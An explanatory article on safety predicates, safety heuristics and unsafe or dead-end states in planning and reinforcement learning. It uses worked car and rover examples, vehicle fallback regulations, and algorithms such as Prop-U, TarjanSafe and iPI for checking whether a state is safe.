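# Safety predicates and safety heuristics in planning and reinforcement learning

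## Failures that cannot be undone

A safety predicate is a test that labels some situations of a controlled system, such as a car or a robot, as safe and the rest as "unknown". A safety heuristic estimates the number of steps from a given situation to the nearest safe one. *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, 2018) introduced both for planners that must choose each action within a fixed time limit. Closely related ideas appear in robotics and machine learning, often under other names.

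Both tools are needed because much of the harm that a machine can do or suffer becomes certain some time before it happens. A car that is too fast and too close to a wall may not have hit it yet, but no driver could prevent the crash. The controller's designer has to keep the car from hitting the wall and also from entering situations where a crash is unavoidable, which are much harder to recognise than the wall itself.

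### States, plans and rewards

In planning, a program works out what to do from a model of the system. A state is a full description of the system at one moment, an action is a choice available in that state, and a transition is the change of state that follows. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, write T(s, a) for the set of states that may follow action a in state s. If that set always has one member, the system is deterministic. A goal is a state the system should reach, and a plan is a sequence of actions that reaches it. When an action can have several outcomes, a fixed sequence is usually not enough, and the planner needs a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each state the system may reach.

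Planners commonly find plans by search. They expand the current state by generating every state that one action can produce, then expand some of those states in turn. Each state in the resulting search tree is a node. The tree soon becomes too large to cover, so a search heuristic h(n) estimates the remaining cost from node n to a goal. The classic algorithm A* always expands the node with the lowest f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the cost so far. Such a heuristic does not account for danger. In the racetrack problem, a standard test in which a car must reach a finish line on a grid, Cserna and colleagues divide the remaining distance by an estimate of the car's top speed. They point out that this heuristic favours states close to the goal, where the car tends to be moving fast and likely to crash.

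Reinforcement learning replaces much of the model with experience. Its usual setting is the Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each step gives a numerical reward. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the value function of a policy as the expected sum of rewards from a state onwards. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k.

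A learner explores by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, to find out which actions yield reward. The guarantees for most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes this as a world where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", and objects that most physical systems are not ergodic. Its example is a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash.

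### A car that needs ten cells to stop

The racetrack problem has a version small enough to work by hand. The road is a single line of cells. At each step, the driver lowers the car's speed by one, keeps it the same, or raises it by one, and the car then advances by its new speed. The car cannot move backward. A wall fills one cell ahead, and the car crashes if a move takes it into or through that cell. The state consists of the car's speed and the wall's position relative to the car.

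If the car brakes as hard as possible from speed 5, its speed drops to 4, 3, 2, 1 and then 0, so it needs 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 cells to stop. From any speed v, it needs v(v − 1)/2 cells. If the wall is in the 11th cell ahead, the car stops in the 10th. If the wall is in the 8th cell, the car crashes, because two steps of braking use up seven cells and the next move is at least two cells long. The car also crashes if the wall is in the 10th cell, although it has slowed to speed 1 by then.

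The car can therefore be in four kinds of state:

- failed, when it has hit the wall;
- unsafe, when it has hit nothing but every sequence of actions ends in the wall, as at speed 5 with the wall in the 8th cell;
- recoverable, when it is moving and can still stop in time, as at speed 5 with the wall in the 11th cell;
- at rest, when its speed is zero and the driver can keep it at zero for ever.

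One approach to the wall passes through three of them. The driver starts at speed 4, accelerates once, and then brakes as hard as the rules allow.

| Step | Action just taken | Speed | Wall is in | Cells needed to stop | Kind of state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 4 | 13th cell ahead | 6 | recoverable |
| 1 | speed up | 5 | 8th cell ahead | 10 | unsafe |
| 2 | brake | 4 | 4th cell ahead | 6 | unsafe |
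| 3 | brake | 3 | next cell | 3 | unsafe |
| 4 | brake | 2 | reached | – | failed |

The mistake is the acceleration at the start, three steps before the crash. If the driver had held speed 4, the car would have needed only six cells to stop, and the wall would have been in the 9th. Schmalz and Jain call such a state-action pair a fault, meaning that the state is safe but the action can lead to an unsafe one.

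Recoverable states differ in how much room for error they leave. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, call a state critical if the system can still avoid damage from it but at least one available action would cause damage or make it unavoidable. The car at step 0 is in a critical state because pressing the accelerator once makes a crash unavoidable. If the car were at speed 2 with the wall in the same place, its state would not be critical, because even the worst action would leave it at speed 3 with the wall in the 10th cell, and it needs only three cells to stop.

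### Why the crash is too late a signal

Suppose a monitor looks one step ahead and forbids any action that would cause an immediate collision. At step 0 it permits the acceleration, since the car ends the move with seven free cells in front of it. At step 1 it permits all three actions, because speeds of 4, 5 and 6 all leave the car short of the wall. It first intervenes at step 2, when it allows only braking, but by then braking can no longer prevent a crash.

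In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) say that the lookahead for a car approaching a pedestrian never has to exceed the time the car takes to stop completely. They generalize this by assuming that every deterministic system has some number of steps H* within which every unsafe state leads to failure, whatever the actions. For the car on the line, with a top speed of V, H* is V − 1, because braking from V leaves V − 1 moves before the car stands still. A longer lookahead takes more computation, and if the learner has estimated the model from data, small errors in each predicted step feed into the next. Thomas and colleagues rely on H* being short enough for the predictions to stay accurate.

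The definition of an unsafe state can itself do the looking ahead. In Schmalz and Jain's formulation, a state is unsafe if no policy can guarantee that the system avoids failure from it. To compute this, give every failure state the value 1 and every other state the value 0, then repeatedly replace each non-failure state's value by

V(s) ← min over actions a of max over s′ in T(s, a) of V(s′).

The update takes the minimum over actions because the driver chooses the action, and the maximum over outcomes because a guarantee has to hold for the worst one. In the example, the first round of updates gives the value 1 to the state at step 3, where every action hits the wall. The second round gives 1 to the state at step 2, and the third gives 1 to the state at step 1. The state at step 0 keeps the value 0 however many rounds follow, because holding the speed leads to a state that also keeps 0.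 Three rounds take little computation here, but a realistic problem can have an enormous number of states, and a controller with a fraction of a second to act cannot update them all.

A natural alternative in reinforcement learning is to punish the crash and let the learner work out the rest. In principle this is sound, if the punishment is large enough. Thomas and colleagues treat failure as a state that the system never leaves and that costs C at every step. They prove that an optimal policy always prefers safe actions to unsafe ones if

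C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest ordinary rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and H* = 4, the bound comes to about 0.52 per step. The reasoning is easy to follow on these numbers. A car that can no longer stop may still collect up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 ≈ 3.44 in rewards before it hits the wall, and the penalties that follow, discounted for the delay, have to cancel all of it. With a smaller C, driving fast into the wall can be the best-paid course of action.

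This result concerns an optimal policy, but a learner does not start with one. A model-free learner has no model to predict with and relies on rewards it has received, so it must crash before the penalty can affect it. If it updates its estimates one step at a time, the first crash lowers the value only of the action taken at step 3, where every choice was equally bad. The learner needs more experience, which may well include more crashes, before the penalty lowers the value of accelerating at step 0. Those crashes are acceptable in a simulator, but with a real car they are what the designer wanted to prevent.

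Rewards can also be high when damage is already unavoidable. Hans and colleagues built a simple simulation of a gas turbine in which more fuel means more power, but also a "humming" in the combustion chamber that damages the turbine if it grows too strong. Fuel f runs from 0 to just under 1 and changes by at most 0.05 per step. Except at its lowest levels, humming is multiplied by 2f at each step, so it grows whenever f is above one half. A reward below −1 counts as damage. By their equations, a turbine at fuel 0.95 and humming 1 has a reward of about 3.58, close to the maximum of 3.61. If the operator then cuts fuel as fast as possible, humming still climbs through 1.8, 3.1, 4.9 and 7.3 to 10.3, and on the fifth step the reward falls to about −2.2. No other sequence of fuel settings avoids damage, so the starting state was already unsafe despite its high reward.

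### Stuck but undamaged

A dead end is a state from which no goal is reachable. A crashed car is normally in a dead end, and so is a car that is certain to crash before it can reach its goal. These states are also unsafe, but dead ends and unsafe states can each occur without the other.

A state can be recoverable and also a dead end. If the car on the line is moving at speed 5 and the wall is in the 11th cell ahead, it can avoid a crash only by stopping in the 10th cell. If its goal was to park in the 5th cell, it can no longer get there, because it has no reverse gear. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a similar case, a skier who descends a slope into a valley with no lift back up.

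*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) illustrates the difference between avoiding unsafe actions and keeping a way back. In the experiment, a simulated rover explored a model of Martian terrain, 120 by 70 metres, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but never leave. Failure meant attempting a slope of more than 30 degrees. One exploration method respected the slope limit but did not check for a way back. The rover soon reached a place with no safe path to the next measuring point, and exploration stopped there with the rover intact. Another method required a way back but did not check slopes, so it treated every place as reachable from every other. It sent the rover across the rim of the crater and eventually attempted a forbidden slope. Turchetta and colleagues conclude that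 a method has to handle both problems, which seems plainly right for a robot that nobody can retrieve.

NASA's rover Spirit came close to being a real case of an undamaged robot getting stuck. In January 2010, after months of failed attempts to free it from soft soil, NASA redesignated it as a stationary science platform. Astronomy's *Scientists declare Spirit a stationary research platform* (2010) reported that its scientific work would continue if it survived the Martian winter. However, Scientific American's *Unfree Spirit* noted that two of its six wheels no longer worked.

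Conversely, a state can be unsafe without being a dead end, but only if there is some uncertainty. Suppose the road is icy and the car is approaching its parking place, which has a wall behind it. The car parks if the brakes grip and crashes if they fail. The state is not a dead end, because the car can still reach its goal, but it is unsafe, because no policy can guarantee that the car avoids the wall.

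Researchers use these terms inconsistently, which regularly causes confusion. Hans and colleagues use "supercritical" for what Schmalz and Jain call unsafe, and Thomas and colleagues call such states "irrecoverable" if nothing has yet gone wrong in them. Roboticists speak of an inevitable collision state, which *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines as one from which every path the vehicle can fly eventually passes through a forbidden state. Some reinforcement learning researchers use "dead-end" for the same idea. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, apply it to states that lead to failure under any policy, and the test world in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has a "dead-end zone" that pushes the agent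 towards a bad ending whatever it does. Search researchers instead use "dead-end" for a state from which the goal cannot be reached, and Cserna, Gall and Ruml (2019), in *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search*, accordingly call a state safe when some path leads from it to a goal.

For the car, a safety predicate can be the single rule that a state with speed zero is safe, which Cserna, Doyle and colleagues use on the racetrack. The matching safety heuristic is the speed, since each step of braking removes one unit. At speed 5 it gives 5 steps whether the wall is in the 11th cell or the 8th, so a planner that uses it still has to search for an actual stopping path before relying on the estimate.

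## Choosing which states count as safe

The rule that a car at zero speed is safe takes one comparison to evaluate, but it ignores everything else about the car's situation, including whether a truck is coming up behind and whether the car will ever be able to drive on. The planner accepts any state that the safety predicate marks as safe, so the designer has to decide beforehand which states deserve the label.

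### The formal definitions

Cserna and colleagues gave formal definitions in 2019. With N for the set of states, a safety predicate is a function

f_safe: N → {safe, unknown}

which the user of the planner supplies. It has no third answer, "unsafe". "Unknown" covers the unsafe states and also every safe state that the test fails to recognise. Even the answer "safe" carries no guarantee in general, and means only that a goal is probably still reachable.

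A strong safety predicate guarantees that a goal can be reached from every state it marks. It can leave any number of safe states unmarked, so a predicate that marks nothing is strong, and so is one that marks only the goals. Neither helps much. If only the goals are marked, proving another state safe is as hard as solving the original planning problem.

A state is explicitly safe if the predicate marks it, and implicitly safe if a path, called the safety proof, leads from it to a marked state. When the car on the line is moving at speed 5 and the wall is in the 11th cell ahead, the zero-speed rule returns "unknown", but the state is implicitly safe because the car can still stop before the wall. The predicate can therefore be crude, as long as a search can quickly find marked states from where the agent is likely to be.

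The path proves that the agent can reach the marked state, but whether that state is safe depends on the predicate. If the predicate is too weak, a valid path may lead the agent to an unsafe state.

### Why list safe states and not dead ends

A designer could instead write a test that recognises dead ends. Cserna and colleagues argue that a test for safe states is more practical, because one safe successor is enough to make a state implicitly safe, while a state is an implicit dead end only if all its successors are dead ends. One safe successor is enough because the agent can choose the action that leads to it.

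In the car example, a single sequence of five actions is enough to prove the starting state safe when the wall is in the 11th cell. Proving it unsafe when the wall is in the 8th cell takes more work, even though the car can last only three steps, because a search has to rule out every alternative. It must check 15 actions: three at the start and three in each of the four states that the car can reach without crashing.

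The same asymmetry determines how useful an incomplete list is. Suppose a state has three successors, and a test has an independent 30% chance of recognising each state it should. If all three successors are safe, the test has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of recognising at least one of them. If all three are dead ends, an equally good dead-end test has a 0.3³, or about 3%, chance of recognising them all.

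This reasoning assumes that each action has a single outcome, as Cserna and colleagues did when they introduced the predicate in 2018. Its conclusion weakens, and can even reverse, when a guarantee has to cover several possible outcomes. A state is then safe only if some action has only safe outcomes, and unsafe if every action has at least one unsafe outcome. With three actions, three outcomes per action, and the same 30% tests, the predicate establishes the state's safety about 8% of the time when all nine outcomes are safe. When all nine are unsafe, a test for unsafe states succeeds about 28% of the time. For a robot on slippery ground, where an action can have several outcomes, a partial list of unsafe states may therefore be more useful than a partial list of safe ones.

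A designer can use both a dead-end test and a safety predicate. If the user has a dead-end test, the 2018 planner removes each state the test identifies as soon as the search generates it, then applies the safety predicate to the remaining states.

### Two meanings of "safe"

In the definitions above, a state is safe if a goal is still reachable from it. Roboticists and control engineers more often use "safe" to mean that the system can avoid failure forever. Vermaelen and Holvoet (2023), in *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming*, encountered this difference while planning for a robot that carries workpieces around a factory shared with people. They note that in the planning literature, a "safe solution" is a policy under which the goal is reachable from the starting state. They instead wanted the robot to reach its goals without entering any state that the designer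 has declared unsafe.

In the traffic grid that Cserna and colleagues built, a state can be safe in the second sense but not the first. An agent must cross a 50-by-50 grid from one corner to the opposite one, avoiding obstacles that each move one cell per step. About a tenth of the cells are bunkers, which obstacles bounce off. The predicate marks every state in which the agent is in a bunker. The agent can wait there forever without a collision, but the traffic may be too dense for it ever to reach the far corner. Every marked state therefore lets the agent avoid failure, but the predicate is not strong by the formal definition because the goal may be unreachable from some of those states.

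The opposite case is rarer. In a deterministic system, a path to a goal avoids failure along the way, so failure can only come after the goal is reached. Suppose the car finishes as soon as it crosses a line, at any speed, and a wall stands just beyond the line. A car racing towards the line can reach its goal but may then be unable to avoid the wall. *Safe Temporal Planning for Urban Driving*, by Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, avoids this problem by making zero speed part of the goal. A car at the right place but the wrong speed has reached only a "partial goal", and the planner still has to find a way for it to stop.

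Which meaning a designer needs depends largely on whether someone can retrieve the machine. If a delivery robot waits in a doorway until a technician arrives, its owner loses an afternoon of use, but a Mars rover needs a predicate that satisfies both meanings.

### Somewhere to wait

A state marked as safe is most useful if the agent can stay in it, because a planner that runs out of time can then leave the agent there and keep searching. Cserna and colleagues assume in their proofs that every safe state has an "identity action", which returns the agent to the same state. Without such an action, their planner terminates when it finds no safe path.

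An agent can also stay safe while moving from state to state. In Airspace, a test problem that Cserna and colleagues added in 2019, an agent flies towards a finish line and advances by as many cells per step as its altitude. Obstacles appear only above altitude 1, and the predicate marks altitudes 0 and 1 as safe. At altitude 1 the agent cannot stand still, but it can hold that altitude all the way to the finish. The marked states form an invariant set, which means that the agent can stay inside the set for ever by choosing suitable actions. Similarly, an aeroplane that cannot hover could stay safe by circling in clear air.

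| Setting | States marked safe | Can the agent stay among them? | Is a goal always reachable from them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic grid | agent in a bunker | yes, by not moving | no, traffic may block the way |
| Racetrack | speed zero | yes, by not accelerating | yes, unless obstacles seal off the goal |
| Airspace | altitudes 0 and 1 | yes, by holding the altitude | yes, along altitude 1 |
| Town driving | car stopped | yes | not guaranteed |
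| Motorway driving | car stopped at the roadside | yes | only if the car can rejoin the traffic |

The number of states marked safe matters as well as their quality. When one cell in ten is a bunker, about 93% of the cells away from the grid's edge have a bunker within three moves, ignoring traffic. With one bunker in a hundred cells, the agent would have to look 11 moves ahead for the same chance, and an exhaustive search would cover up to 1,156 combinations of cell and time step instead of 44. This is a reason to mark as many states as the designer can without marking any wrongly.

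### When standing still is not enough

On the racetrack the obstacles never move, which is why zero speed works so well there. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, shows what changes when they do. Consider a robot on a line with speed v and a maximum acceleration of a in either direction. To avoid a fixed object ahead, it needs a distance of

d = v²/2a.

If the object comes towards the robot at speed u, stopping is no longer sufficient. The robot must stop and then reverse until it retreats at speed u, which takes a distance of

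d = (v + u)²/2a.

For a robot moving at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared, the first formula gives a required distance of 10 metres. If an object is approaching at 10 metres per second, the second formula gives 40 metres. Even at rest, the robot needs 10 metres to avoid that object. If the object is 8 metres away, the resting robot cannot escape, but the zero-speed rule still marks its state as safe.

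Fraichard describes much the same rule in the museum tour-guide robots Minerva, Rhino and Robox, which accepted a velocity if it allowed them to stop before hitting anything and treated moving objects as stationary. They spent long periods among crowds without noticeable collision problems, but Fraichard conjectures that this was only because the visitors got out of the way. Nobody tested this conjecture, but it is plausible, and it suggests that such predicates rely on the seldom stated assumption that people will avoid a stopped robot. Some roboticists openly accept this limitation and settle for "passive motion safety", a guarantee that the robot will be at rest if a collision occurs.

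The exact alternative is to find every inevitable collision state, from which no trajectory avoids a crash, and mark all other states as safe. Fraichard and Asama set out this concept in *Inevitable collision states*, taking into account the dynamics of both the robot and the obstacles, fixed or moving. They apply it to a robot with limited sensors in a partly unknown environment, and require motions that let the robot avoid a crash even if an unexpected obstacle appears.

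This definition is hard to improve on, at least where collision is the only failure that matters, but testing a state against it takes a lot of computation because the test compares every trajectory open to the robot with the obstacles' motion over an unlimited future. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* describes most approximations as either overly conservative or without proper guarantees, and its own method achieves indefinite safety in only two special cases. Slow machines can often do without the exact set. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of Steven LaValle's planning textbook, explains that the set is hardly larger than the collision states themselves at low speeds but grows dramatically as speed increases.

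*Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek and Althoff, offers a workable compromise for cars. They call a state safe if a collision-free trajectory leads from it to another safe state. Because this definition refers to itself, it needs a starting point, which they take from traffic law. If the vehicle ahead has stopped, standing still behind it within a permitted stretch of the lane is safe. They then work backwards in time, adding at each step the states from which the car can reach the set already found.

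The result includes states in which the car is moving. One family consists of states with enough distance to the vehicle ahead. If both vehicles brake as hard as they can, the car needs a gap of

v²/2a − w²/2b + δv,

or zero if this is negative. Here v and a are its own speed and braking, w and b are those of the vehicle ahead, and δ is the car's reaction time. At 30 metres per second behind a vehicle doing 20, with braking of 8 metres per second squared for both and a reaction time of half a second, the gap is about 46 metres. A second family consists of states from which the car can swerve into the next lane in time. Together they still miss some safe states, because the last possible escape combines braking with steering. In return, the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of road users.

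The predicate is only as reliable as its assumptions about those road users. If the vehicle ahead runs into stationary traffic and stops instantly, the car in the example needs 71 metres instead of 46. Pek and Althoff argue that their car would not be accountable for such a crash, since the other driver broke the rules. That is a reasonable standard for a manufacturer, but it changes the meaning of "safe" to something closer to "not at fault".

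### Safe states in vehicle rules

Engineers had to decide which state a failing machine should end up in long before search researchers wrote predicates, and their terminology is not much more consistent. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found that recent publications on automated driving widely use terms such as "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" without defining them, and that this is largely true of automotive safety standards too. Roughly, a fail-safe system goes to a safe state after a fault, and a fail-operational one keeps working.

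European Union law defines the state that a driverless car should fall back to. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) calls it a minimal risk condition, a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". The car reaches this state through a minimal risk manoeuvre, which a backup policy would carry out in the terms of this field. A sensor can check whether the car is stable and stopped. The rest of the definition is comparative, since the state must reduce the risk of a crash but need not eliminate it. Because the car may stop in a poor place, an operator on board may then ask it to move at up to 6 km/h to a preferable location nearby.

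A stop of this kind can be a dead end for the planner. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for cars that park themselves. If such a car recognises misuse or damage, it must go directly to the minimal risk condition, and it may leave that condition once a person has switched it to manual mode and drives it. The car avoids failure but will not reach its parking space by itself.

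Whether a stopped car counts as safe depends on the road. Cserna and colleagues count any stopped car as safe in town driving, but add in a footnote that a motorway might require the car to pull over. Herold, Liebler and Winner, engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, also say the safe state depends on the driving situation and the type of road, and point out that it determines how much backup equipment a car needs. After a fault, working brakes may be enough if stopping in the lane is acceptable, but the car also needs working steering if it has to reach the hard shoulder.

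Regulators have left much of the choice of safe states open. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted Regulation No. 185 on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. Related texts use the term "mitigated risk condition". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of proposed guidance, the requirements specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how or where. Under the guidance, the car is expected to be fully stopped with the parking brake on. Examples range from stopping in the lane to leaving the motorway or driving to the nearest parking spot.

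Those are very different states to a safety predicate. SAE, the engineering body behind many vehicle standards, raised the issue in April 2026, while the regulation was still a draft. In *ADS* (2026), a comment on the reporting rules, SAE noted that manufacturers would not have to report a car that reached the condition in an unsafe stop location, and that the draft did not define such a location. China's mandatory standard, published in July 2026, goes somewhat further. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the car must be able to change lanes on its way to the minimum risk condition when a person who should take over fails to do so.

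### The cost of each mistake

If the predicate marks an unsafe state as safe, the agent may head for it in an emergency and come to harm there. Every state from which the search finds a path to the mislabelled one also implicitly counts as safe, and the agent may commit itself to any of them. One mislabelled state can therefore cause errors across a large region of the state space, and the agent cannot detect them from inside the search.

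If the predicate returns "unknown" for a safe state, the search can often still establish that the state is safe by finding a path from it to another state marked safe. Otherwise the agent takes a detour or slows down. Cserna and colleagues point out that on the racetrack, a planner that looks k steps ahead and requires a path to a standstill never lets the car exceed a speed of k − 1.

If the predicate omits too many safe states, though, the agent may not move at all. Suppose that the car on the line may stop only in lay-bys, 100 cells apart. It needs at least 20 steps to get from rest in one lay-by to rest in the next: it accelerates to speed 10 over 55 cells, then brakes over the remaining 45. A planner that looks 19 steps ahead finds no safety proof for any action except staying put, so the car never leaves the lay-by, although the road is clear and every part of the predicate is correct.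 If any standstill counted as safe, a lookahead of two steps would be enough to get it moving. The designer can mark more places as safe, search further ahead, or, as Pek and Althoff do, mark some states in which the car is still moving.

These criteria may all be inadequate in a crowd. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* reports that the set of possible inevitable collision states among many people or robots is often so large that a robot avoiding them all has to stop and wait too often. Its method instead estimates the probability of a collision from each state and lets the robot enter states where that probability is acceptably low. The robot can then move through the crowd, but someone has to choose the acceptable probability, and a state that passes the test may still lead to a collision.

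## Checking that a state marked safe is safe

A program can check the labels that a safety predicate gives if the designer has a model of the system that lists the actions available in each state and the possible outcomes of each action. When every action has a single outcome, the program can show that a state is safe by finding one path from it that avoids failure and ends somewhere the system can stay, such as a loop. When actions have several outcomes, an unfavorable outcome can take the system off any particular path, so the program has to find a policy that avoids failure whichever outcomes occur.

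### One bad outcome is enough

The update rule given earlier for the car on the line covers both cases:

V(s) ← min over actions a of max over s′ in T(s, a) of V(s′).

Failure states have the value 1, and all other states start at 0. For the car, each action had one outcome, so the maximum made no difference. It matters in a system like this one:

- in state A, action a1 leads to B or C, and action a2 leads to D;
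- in B, the only action leads to failure;
- in C and in D, the only action leads back to the same state.

In the first round of updates, B gets the value 1. A keeps the value 0, because B, C and D all had the value 0 when the round began. In the second round, a1 has the worst-case value max(V(B), V(C)) = max(1, 0) = 1, and a2 has the value V(D) = 0, so

V(A) = min(1, 0) = 0.

Later rounds change nothing. A is safe because a policy that chooses a2 stays in D forever. The pair (A, a1) is a fault because A is safe but a1 can lead to the unsafe state B. Without a2, the second round would give V(A) = 1 and A would be unsafe, even though a1 may well lead to C, where nothing bad ever happens.

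The starting values matter because the rule can have more than one solution. C's only action leads back to C, so the rule requires only that V(C) = V(C), which both 0 and 1 satisfy. A program that started every state at 1 would declare the whole system unsafe. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, by Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), proves that updates starting from 0 converge to the smallest solution, which is the correct one.

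The rule also ignores probabilities. If a1 led to B once in a million attempts, A without a2 would still count as unsafe. This is too strict where some risk is unavoidable. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of crossing a road at the risk of being hit by a meteorite. A designer could instead set an upper limit on the probability of failure, but the paper leaves the harder analysis this requires to future work.

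A designer can sometimes check a whole predicate without computing V. Suppose that no marked state is a failure state, and that every marked state has at least one action whose outcomes are all marked. A policy that always picks such an action never leaves the marked set, so every marked state is safe. In the example, a predicate that marks A and D passes this check. One that marks A and C fails, although both states are safe, because a2 leads from A to the unmarked state D. A predicate that fails may therefore mark only safe states, but too few of them to pass. The check proves only that failure can be avoided, and a strong predicate also needs a route from every marked state to a goal.

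### Three algorithms

Updating every state over and over is wasteful, and for a large system it is impossible. Schmalz and Jain compare three algorithms that decide whether one given state is safe. (For machines that move continuously, engineers compute a safety value function instead of a table of zeros and ones.)

The first algorithm, Prop-U, works backwards from failure. It keeps a list of unsafe states to process, which at first contains only the failure states. It takes a state off the list and crosses out every action that could lead to it. A state with no actions left is unsafe and joins the list. In the example, Prop-U processes the failure state and crosses out B's only action, so B joins the list. It then processes B and crosses out a1. A still has a2, so it doesn't join the list, and the algorithm stops because the list is empty.

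Prop-U processes each transition at most once, so its running time is at worst proportional to bm, where m is the number of actions, counted separately for each state, and b is the largest number of outcomes any action has. Schmalz and Jain think it unlikely that any algorithm has a better worst case. On their test problems, however, Prop-U ran out of memory before it had propagated anything. It has to begin by listing the failure states, and a short failure condition can describe an enormous number of them. Some of the problems have 80 whole-number variables with values up to 70, which allows more than 10^147 combinations. If the failure condition involves only two of those variables, every combination of the other 78 produces a separate failure state.

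Schmalz and Jain also tried storing whole sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are compressed flowcharts of yes-or-no questions. The failure condition fitted easily into such a diagram, but after a few steps of backward propagation the diagrams grew so large that the program ran out of memory again.

TarjanSafe, which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2025, works forwards from the state being checked. It picks an action and checks each outcome in the same way, finishing one before starting the next. If an outcome is unsafe, it tries another action, and if no actions remain, it marks the state unsafe. In the example, it might try a1, find that B leads to failure, switch to a2 and reach D, which is safe because it only leads back to itself. It never has to list the failure states, because it only checks whether each state it reaches is one.

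Loops complicate the safety check. When the search returns to a state it is still examining, it has found a loop that can be followed forever, but the loop is safe only if none of its states can lead to failure. The search cannot establish this until it has finished examining the whole group of states that can reach one another, so TarjanSafe does not record any state in the group as safe before then. TarjanSafe is named after Tarjan's 1972 algorithm, which identifies such groups.

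This caution can make TarjanSafe take exponential time. Schmalz and Jain construct a system of d layers with two states each, in which an action can lead to either state of the next layer and the last layer leads back to the start. Every state is safe, but the whole system is one loop, so TarjanSafe can't record any state as safe until the end, and it examines the same states again along each of the 2^d paths. With 30 layers, there are 62 states and more than a billion paths. They give the worst case as 2^m for m actions, but this construction has 2d + 2 actions, so it only shows growth of about 2^(m/2), which is still impractical for a large system.

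Schmalz and Jain's own algorithm, iPI, avoids the repetition. It is a form of policy iteration, so it starts with a policy and repairs it until it works. In each pass, it follows the current policy from the starting state and visits each reachable state only once. If the policy's action leads to a state known to be unsafe, iPI tries the next action, and if every action fails, it marks the current state unsafe. It stops when a pass reaches no unsafe state or when it marks the starting state unsafe.

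Loops can also make more than one pass necessary. The algorithm may accept a state because it leads back into a loop that looks safe, then find an unsafe state in that loop later in the same pass. The next pass corrects the error. Each unsuccessful pass marks at least one more state as unsafe, so with n states there are at most n passes. On the layered system, iPI needs one pass through the 62 states.

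| Algorithm | Best case, if the state is safe | Worst case | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prop-U | number of failure states | bm | has to list every failure state |
| TarjanSafe | size of the smallest safe policy | exponential | re-examines states inside large loops |
| iPI | size of the smallest safe policy | bmn | slower than Prop-U in the worst case |

The size of a policy here is the number of states the system can reach while following it. Any algorithm that proves a policy safe must do at least this much work, because it has to check that none of those states is a failure.

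Each run in the experiments was limited to 15 minutes and 12 GB of memory. The problems included stacking blocks, balancing a pendulum, following another car, and driving a truck along a line without passing either end. The variants of iPI solved almost all of them within a second, and TarjanSafe did about as well overall. Loops helped both algorithms, because a safe policy can often repeat a short cycle of states.

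Schmalz and Jain added a problem based on the game Flappy Bird to show where TarjanSafe struggles. A bird moves up or down between fixed obstacles, and each move may or may not also carry it to the right. When it reaches the right edge, it starts again from the left, so a safe policy is a single long loop with very many routes through it. For safe states in this problem, iPI scaled exponentially better than TarjanSafe. For unsafe states the two did not differ significantly, because the search can prove a state unsafe before listing all the routes.

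The order in which iPI tried the actions made little difference. A variant that tried the learned policy's preferred action first was slower than using the order in the model, because sorting the actions took more time than it saved.

iPI was the best of the algorithms in these tests, which did not include planners built to reach goals. Such a planner could also decide whether a state is safe if the problem were converted first. The conversion adds an artificial goal as a possible outcome of every action in a non-failure state and makes every failure state inescapable. If every outcome of a repeated action eventually occurs, a policy is then certain to reach the artificial goal exactly when it avoids failure. Schmalz and Jain describe this conversion but did not compare it with iPI, partly because the strongest planners require a different input language.

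### Finding the decision that caused a crash

Jain and colleagues built TarjanSafe to test learned neural network policies. A crash alone does not show that such a policy is bad, because the crash may have been unavoidable. *Debugging a Policy*, which introduced the general framework, counts a state as a bug only if some other policy would have done better from it. For safety, this means that the learned policy can fail from the state although some other policy would be safe from there. A program that makes this judgement is called a test oracle, and any of the three algorithms can serve as one.

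Finding a bug does not show which decision was wrong. If a car accelerates towards a wall, every safe state on the way is a bug. In Jain and colleagues' example, this includes the state 27 steps earlier, when the car turned a corner. They therefore look for the wrong decision by working backwards from the crash and using an oracle to check whether each earlier state was safe.

Jain and colleagues find crashes to analyse by fuzzing, which means running the policy many times under conditions chosen to provoke failure. The policy picks the actions and the fuzzer picks their outcomes, favouring those that reduce the distance to failure. If failure means that a variable x falls to b or below, for example, the distance is |x − b|. When several conditions must all hold for failure, the fuzzer adds their distances, and when any one is enough, it takes the smallest.

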